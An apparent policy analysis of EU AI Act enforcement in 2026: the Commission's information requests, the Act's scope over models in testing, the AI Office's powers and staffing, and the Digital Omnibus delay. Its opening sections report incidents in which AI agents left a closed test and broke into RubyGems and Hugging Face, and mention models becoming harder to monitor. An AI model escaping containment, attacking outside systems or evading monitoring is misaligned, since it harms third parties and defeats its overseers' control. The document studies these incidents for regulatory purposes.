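The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, after the break-ins at RubyGems and Hugging Face. On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 providers received the requests, which covered protection against security threats, access for outside testers and monitoring after release. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, said the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*).

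OpenAI and Anthropic had also voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. Constantin writes, citing a Euronews report of 14 October, that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies further requests. A few days earlier, the European Commission had convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked the two companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

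On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

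OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for anything it did before 2 August 2026, when the article on fines began to apply, even though the duties were already in force. This defence would be weaker for a failure that continued after that date. For example, OpenAI had still not filed a formal report on RubyGems in September, and a risk assessment that was inadequate in July may still have been inadequate in August.

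### Does the Act cover a model in testing?

Companies can point to two exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer built and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before it is on the market or in service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around when a product reaches the market. Gori sees no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. The Commission holds that the systemic-risk rules apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the large pre-training run until retirement.

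The scientific exclusion is unlikely to help the companies. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, stresses the words "specifically" and "sole", which require the developer to have built the model only for science. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, but the Act defines neither, so Pistillo looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, which makes the same distinction. Under that regulation, scientific research means controlled work with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research can include scaling up production in a factory.

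By analogy, training a small model to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour would be scientific research, but improving a commercial model's training would not. Pistillo admits that size is an uncertain guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is huge and is still scientific research. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to show that they built Sol or Claude only for science.

Article 2(8) is a better defence because it also covers the testing of commercial models. It has its own exception: "Testing in real world conditions shall not be covered by that exclusion." Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. A hospital trying out a diagnostic tool on patients fits that definition. An agent that breaks into Hugging Face is certainly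 acting in the real world, but OpenAI had planned a closed test, which its agents left. A court might still decide that a test loses its protection once the company loses control of it, but the Commission would have to persuade the court despite the definition.

Other parts of the Act give the Commission better support. Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, and the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends. Both provisions would be odd if the Act did not apply to a model until its release. But under Recital 97, providers' duties should apply once a model is on the market. Article 3(63) goes further and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release from the definition of a general-purpose model. The Code calls for signatories to manage risk throughout a model's life, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

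One way to reconcile these provisions is to apply the rules to a model once it reaches the market, and then hold its provider responsible for how it handled the model beforehand. Whether the rules covered the escape would then depend largely on which model escaped. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time of the test, Article 2(8) would not protect OpenAI, because it covers only activity before release. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also treat later training by the same company as part of the same model's lifecycle, so an experimental version of a released model might count as released.

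A model that only the company's own staff use is a harder case. Pistillo argues that the Act can cover it, in three steps:

1. A model connected to tools and software is an AI system, and making that system available for a company's "own use in the Union" counts as putting it into service.
2. Under Recital 97, a model built into a system that its provider has put into service counts as being on the market.
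3. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, even though no customer has used the model.

The argument could matter a good deal in practice, because developers often use models internally before releasing them. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months. But the first step requires some connection with the EU, such as staff there who use the system. Under Recital 97, the duties also should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo treats the question as open, and a court would probably have to settle it.

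The Commission would find it hardest to apply the Act to a model that had not yet been put into use anywhere, inside or outside the company. Even on Pistillo's broad reading, the Act arguably doesn't cover testing at that stage. The gap is awkward because developers know least about a new model when they start testing it.

Stanciuc reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could also count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission would then focus on what the company had done to prevent a break-in. Gori raises a similar issue about the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori asks whether it is enough for an AI company to say it did not want an incident, or whether regulators should examine its precautions. Examining the precautions makes more sense, because no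 developer wants its agents to hack outsiders. But the Commission would still have to show that the Act covered the model.

### What the Commission can do

| Power | What it allows | Publicly known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for information | Demand documents and answers | Yes, in August and again by October |
| Model evaluation | Test a model or appoint outside experts to do so | None |
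| Interim measures | In urgent cases, keep a model off the market after a preliminary finding | None |
| Corrective measures | Require compliance or mitigation; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| Fines | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The evaluation power is broader than the table shows. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. It can ask for every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off any logging of what its testers do, so that the company cannot watch the tests and prepare for them.

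The Commission can use these powers before it opens formal proceedings. To check compliance, though, the Act lets it evaluate a model only if the information it has gathered is insufficient, which explains why it started with questions. A provider gets at least 21 days to respond to preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, or five years from when the conduct ends if it is continuing.

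Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act for the European Parliament, thinks the AI Office has the legal powers it needs. He told Soares that the Commission must give the office the political backing, resources and technical expertise to use those powers immediately. He wants clearer rules and fines large enough to discourage irresponsible companies, but he does not want to ban research.

Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, regards restrictions on the market as one of the Act's strongest tools, but thinks companies could get around them by saying that they have fixed the problem, or that they have shut down the model and now use another. Pandit wants regulators to check whether companies are keeping their promises under the Code and to clarify what safeguards they can require. One such safeguard would be to restrict a model's internet access until its developer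 has solved the safety problem. This suits the 2026 incidents better than a recall, because agents can attack a company from a test environment without being on sale in Europe.

The Commission has resisted calls for new safeguards. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a pause so safety research could catch up. When reporters asked about this, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that the incidents had shown current safeguards to be "entirely inadequate". The Commission's answer is plausible for models already on the market, where the Commission can order changes and fine companies that refuse. It is much less convincing for a model in its first tests, and it leaves open whether the AI Office has enough staff.

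### A safety unit of about 40

Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. Uuk notes that The New York Times put the AI safety unit at about 40 people in late September. The unit may not have grown, because Pisonero Hernández had reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The same small group has to examine the replies to the August requests, follow up several incidents and prepare any formal cases against two of the world's largest AI companies.

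Some of the sharpest criticism has come from Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. According to Uuk, Voss said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods do not suit such a fast-moving field. Voss also complained that the Commission had neglected the question of who is liable for harm caused by AI.

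Risto Uuk called the requests for information "a necessary first step" but not enough to enforce the Act. His criticism was fair in September, though a slow start was to be expected because the AI Office had been using its powers for only a few weeks. By December, the lack of any known evaluation was harder to excuse, given how serious the incidents were.

The AI Office can get help from outside experts and its scientific panel. Mätzler reports that the office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. Whistleblowers could be especially useful, since 40 people cannot follow every test at every company. More staff would not settle whether to step up regulation, however. The New York Times also found that von der Leyen and her commissioners had yet to decide this because they feared the economic and geopolitical consequences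 of acting alone.

### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026, three organisations that work on AI policy and safety, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, published an open letter to the EU's national leaders. Two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, joined them, as did researchers including Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard AI textbook. According to Uuk's summary, their main demands are that the Commission follow up its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market, and that the EU be able to verify what providers declare about themselves, including compute use and test results. They also support Canada's proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and they argue that these measures would benefit European companies.

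According to the letter, AI systems attacked European IT systems in loss-of-control incidents. The Commission was more cautious in public and was still asking the companies where the EU had been affected. But the demand for verification does not depend on where the victims were.

Providers currently calculate their own training compute, run most of their own evaluations, set their own risk tiers and decide whether an incident is serious enough to report. The Commission can fine a provider for giving false or misleading information in reply to a formal request, but the AI Office first has to discover that the information is wrong. That can be hard, as the RubyGems attack shows. The site was dealing with the attack in May, but OpenAI did not publicly confirm that its agents were involved until September.

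The Commission already has much of the legal authority it would need to check such claims, at least for models that the Act clearly covers, but doing the checks would be harder. To verify a compute figure, the AI Office would need detailed records from the data centres where the model was trained. To verify a company's test results, it would have to repeat the tests or design its own, and an evaluation like the one before the Hugging Face break-in can involve more than a thousand agents. The office would need computing power, a secure place to run such tests, and specialists who could prevent another escape.

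## The campaign to delay the Act: does it hold back innovation?

Companies asked for a delay to two sets of rules in the Act, those on high-risk systems and those on general-purpose models. They won a delay only to the rules on high-risk systems. Despite a year of pressure to postpone the Act, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on schedule in August 2026.

### From an open letter to an amending law

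On 3 July 2025, 46 European business leaders, including the heads of Airbus, ASML, Lufthansa, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI company Mistral, published a letter to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They asked for a two-year pause, or "clock-stop", on the rules for high-risk AI systems, due to apply in August 2026, and on those for AI models, due to apply within a month (Kroet, 2025, *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*). The Star's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* (2025) quotes their complaint that complex regulation threatened both future European champions and the ability of all industries to use AI.

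Until then, most of the lobbying against the Act had come from large US technology companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. Airbus and Mercedes-Benz deal with the Act mainly as companies that use AI or build it into products. Mistral was unusual among the signatories because it develops general-purpose models.

The Commission did not agree to a general grace period, as Agence Europe reported in *European Commission not opening door to generalised "grace period"*. The Act's rules for AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 as planned.

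Two weeks after the letter, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the Code of Practice. Kroet (2025), in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, quotes him as saying that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". He objected that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta shared the concerns of the companies behind the letter, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta warns that EU code could stifle AI innovation*.

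Kaplan's second reason has some basis. For example, Article 55 does not mention independent evaluators, but the Code requires signatories to use them or explain why they have not. His first reason is weaker, because refusing to sign leaves Meta with the same duties and less certainty about how to prove it meets them. OpenAI saw the Code as a workable way to meet the rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral signed too, although it had asked for a pause.

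In September 2025 Mario Draghi proposed a narrower pause, closer to the eventual law. Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had written an influential report on European competitiveness the year before. He called the Act a source of uncertainty and wanted to pause the high-risk rules until policymakers better understood their drawbacks. He did not ask to pause the rules for AI models, and he said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications.

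The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus that November. Negotiators expected to agree on it in late April 2026, but a dispute over product-safety law delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The new law entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, set these dates:

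| Rules | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models, including the systemic-risk rules | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission enforcement of the model rules | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

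The Omnibus justifies the delay on practical grounds. Both the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities meant to supervise companies were late, so starting on time would have raised costs unnecessarily. This argument is much narrower than the claim that the Act stifles innovation.

The delay may give some systems a lasting exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules begin to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that launches hiring software in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it unchanged without complying. Under the original timetable, it would have had to comply from the start. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

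The Omnibus also moved machinery from the Act's main high-risk rules to a separate law on machinery safety, and softened the duty to train staff in using AI. But from December 2026 it bans AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent.

The Omnibus does not amend the central provisions for general-purpose models, Articles 51 to 55, which contain the compute threshold, the open-source exemption and the systemic-risk rules. The National Law Review warned companies against reading the Omnibus as a broad pause on AI regulation.

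The Omnibus did change some rules related to those articles. The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice through an implementing act, a kind of binding secondary law, though it must still publish its assessment of whether a code is adequate. Recital 41 says that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity", which contradicts CSET's description of the Code. Signatories can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate. The Omnibus also requires the AI Office to have adequate resources, but leaves the amount to the budget process.

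Companies had campaigned for lighter regulation, but the law that granted the delay also gave the AI Office more power. The largest change is that the Office alone now supervises most AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. It can inspect a company's premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

### Cost, uncertainty and overlap

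The complaint that the Act stifles innovation combines several claims: compliance costs too much, the law is unclear, it duplicates other laws, it keeps products out of Europe, and it drives away companies or investment. *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation* (Hacker, Kilian and Costas, 2025) provides detailed evidence on the first three. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study. The German AI Association, an industry group, supported it and gave the researchers access to its networks.

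In September and October 2025 the researchers held 15 interviews with companies and civil society organisations, some with more than one person, and a workshop with 15 participants. They recorded and transcribed the conversations. Two researchers then labelled what people said, grouped the labels into themes and combined the themes into broader findings, without starting from a theory (inductive coding).

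Most participants supported the Act's aims. SAP, the German software company, said it was easier to comply with one European law than with 27 national ones. The companies complained mainly about the high-risk rules.

They described the cost in terms of staff time and paperwork. Jungheinrich, which makes forklift trucks, complained of having to write 20 or 50 documents and keep them up to date. Julia Hoxha, who runs the medical software company Zana, said that a start-up making a high-risk device must hire a regulatory officer on its first day. These accounts are plausible, and the Omnibus itself refers to "a compliance burden that is heavier than expected", but they do not provide an estimate of what the Act costs.

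Uncertainty seems to have changed what some companies do. An engineering company could not tell when a system became high-risk, and the EU had not published the examples the company was expecting. Some companies avoided high-risk products, while others put off compliance until there was an authority to enforce it. Maria Zerhusen of Empion, a recruitment technology company, said this put companies that took the law seriously at a disadvantage.

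BMW objected that under the model rules, a company that heavily modifies a model becomes its provider and takes on duties, such as those on copyright, that only the original developer has the information to fulfil. The problem is real, but pausing the original developer's duties would not help BMW, because it needs more information from that developer.

The complaint about overlap is the best supported, because anyone can check it by comparing the laws. N26, an online bank, estimated that about 90% of the Act's conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the requirements, repeated what German banking rules already required. The Act lets banks use their existing governance systems to meet part of its quality management requirements, but Hacker and colleagues call this a rare case of successful integration. Medical software companies feared two separate assessments of the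 same product. The Omnibus partly addresses the overlap by requiring the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where product-safety laws already give equal protection and the Act's requirements can be limited.

All this overlap concerns the high-risk rules. The systemic-risk rules overlap less with older law, since no banking or medical regulation requires a company to test whether its model might help someone build a biological weapon.

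Hacker and colleagues would move the rules on AI in employment into a separate directive and leave credit scoring and insurance to financial law. They would also remove monitoring duties that liability law already imposes. For general-purpose models, however, their main proposals would add duties. They would limit the open-source exemption to small and medium-sized companies and require model providers to help companies that build high-risk systems on their models. They would also split the Code into three so its safety chapter could change faster than the rest.

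Interviews are a good way to learn how a rule causes trouble inside a company, and N26's example gives lawmakers a specific problem to fix. But interviews cannot show how common the trouble is or how much innovation it prevents. The researchers chose participants for variety, so the sample does not represent European companies as a whole, and companies have an incentive to stress burdens in interviews that will be used to advise lawmakers.

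Interviewees' impressions can also be wrong. Zerhusen described the Act as about a thousand pages long, but it takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal. She suggested it might be one of the biggest regulatory obstacles to innovation in Europe, yet she called its requirements "by no means unfeasible" and said Empion was not losing deals over customers' worries. The high-risk rules had not begun to apply, so the interviewees were all describing preparations and fears rather than experience of complying with them.

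### Withheld products and lost investment

Companies have held AI products back from Europe, but two of the best-known cases were about other laws. In June 2024 Apple postponed its Apple Intelligence features in the EU and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which regulates competition on large platforms. A month later, Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model that handles images as well as text. It cited unpredictable European regulation, but its main dispute was with data protection authorities over training on Europeans' data. The AI Act had not yet entered into force when either company made its announcement, so neither case shows that the Act keeps products out.

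The systemic-risk rules could delay a future release, because the Code requires a risk assessment first. To judge whether the rules had failed, one would need to know whether the company spent the delay finding and fixing a danger or waiting for officials to answer questions.

There is even less evidence that investment is leaving. Participants in the Bertelsmann study said that cost and uncertainty made investors sceptical, especially about young companies. To show that the Act reduced investment, a study would have to separate the Act's effect from the effects of Europe's smaller venture capital market, energy prices and other digital laws. It could compare companies that the Act affects with similar ones that it does not, before and after the rules became likely. The Bertelsmann study was not designed to do this, and neither it nor the Omnibus identifies a causal effect of the Act on investment,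 companies leaving or release dates.

This does not prove that the effect is zero, because a start-up that drops a high-risk product before building it leaves little trace in the statistics. But the evidence for repairing the high-risk rules is much stronger than the evidence for postponing the systemic-risk rules, which the available research barely covers.

### Are the rules aimed at the right risks?

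A law can also do harm by misplacing its burdens. The legal scholar Martin Ebers argues that the Act does this, because it claims to match duties to risk but often fails to. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, promoted his report in *AI Act Lacks Genuine Risk-Based Approach, Reveals New Study With Concrete Fixes* (2024). It says that it commissioned the June 2024 version and that the report is independent. Ebers later published a version in an academic journal. The funding is a reason to check his arguments carefully, but they depend mostly on the text of the Act, which anyone can read.

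Ebers says lawmakers chose the high-risk categories without enough evidence and without weighing the benefits of AI against its harms. Nobody explained how they picked the listed fields, such as education and employment. A harmless tool that finds duplicate entries in a data set can fall into a listed field, and its maker must then document why it should be exempt. Ebers wants the Commission to use its existing powers to correct the list, which seems sensible whether or not the current rules have slowed innovation.

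Ebers makes a similar criticism of the model rules. The Act normally defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, but it defines systemic risk by its impact on the market or society as a whole, which is much harder to measure. He also regards the compute threshold as a political compromise and wants the AI Office to revise it based on evidence.

The Code, published a year after his report, partly addresses this with its risk scenarios and estimates of probability and severity. The demand for evidence also suits hiring software better than the most extreme risks. Researchers can study thousands of hiring decisions and tell lawmakers whether the software discriminates, but similar statistics on biological attacks planned with AI would exist only after such attacks had happened.

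### Who would gain from another delay?

The systemic-risk rules apply directly to only a few large providers, not to the companies that build products on their models. Pausing these rules would therefore not reduce compliance work for most European companies.

Delaying the Act might even hurt European companies. Many of them build on models that others have trained, and to meet their own obligations they need to know how those models behave and where they fail. The interviewees who asked for clearer responsibilities wanted this kind of predictability. A company choosing a model for a medical product has good reason to want the developer to have tested it thoroughly, even if Article 55 does not entitle the company to see the results.

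Civil society groups in the Bertelsmann study also doubted that delaying the high-risk rules would help. Jürgen Bering of the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties organisation, expected a postponement to relieve the pressure and lead to the same discussion a year later. He said authorities would be short of staff and lenient at first anyway, but a formal pause would stop them from acting even against deliberate and serious violations. Michael Kolain of the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie accused large technology companies of slowing the process down and then using the delay to argue for more. Late standards did become the official reason for the Omnibus, but the interviews do not establish that companies made them late.

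SAP gave the best answer to Bering, saying that a longer timetable would give companies and regulators time to learn from each other and would not let its own teams relax. Postponing once because the standards are not ready is reasonable, particularly for small companies that would otherwise have to pay lawyers to guess what the standards will say.

A second postponement would be harder to defend. Companies that prepared for August 2026 have already spent money that their slower competitors saved, and each extension rewards companies for waiting. The Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, argues that repeated delay also damages the EU's credibility. The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards, but lawmakers chose fixed dates, which are easier to plan around. Under the Omnibus, the Commission is to have standards and guidance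 in place "in due time". If the standards and guidance are late again, companies can make the same case for a delay in 2027.
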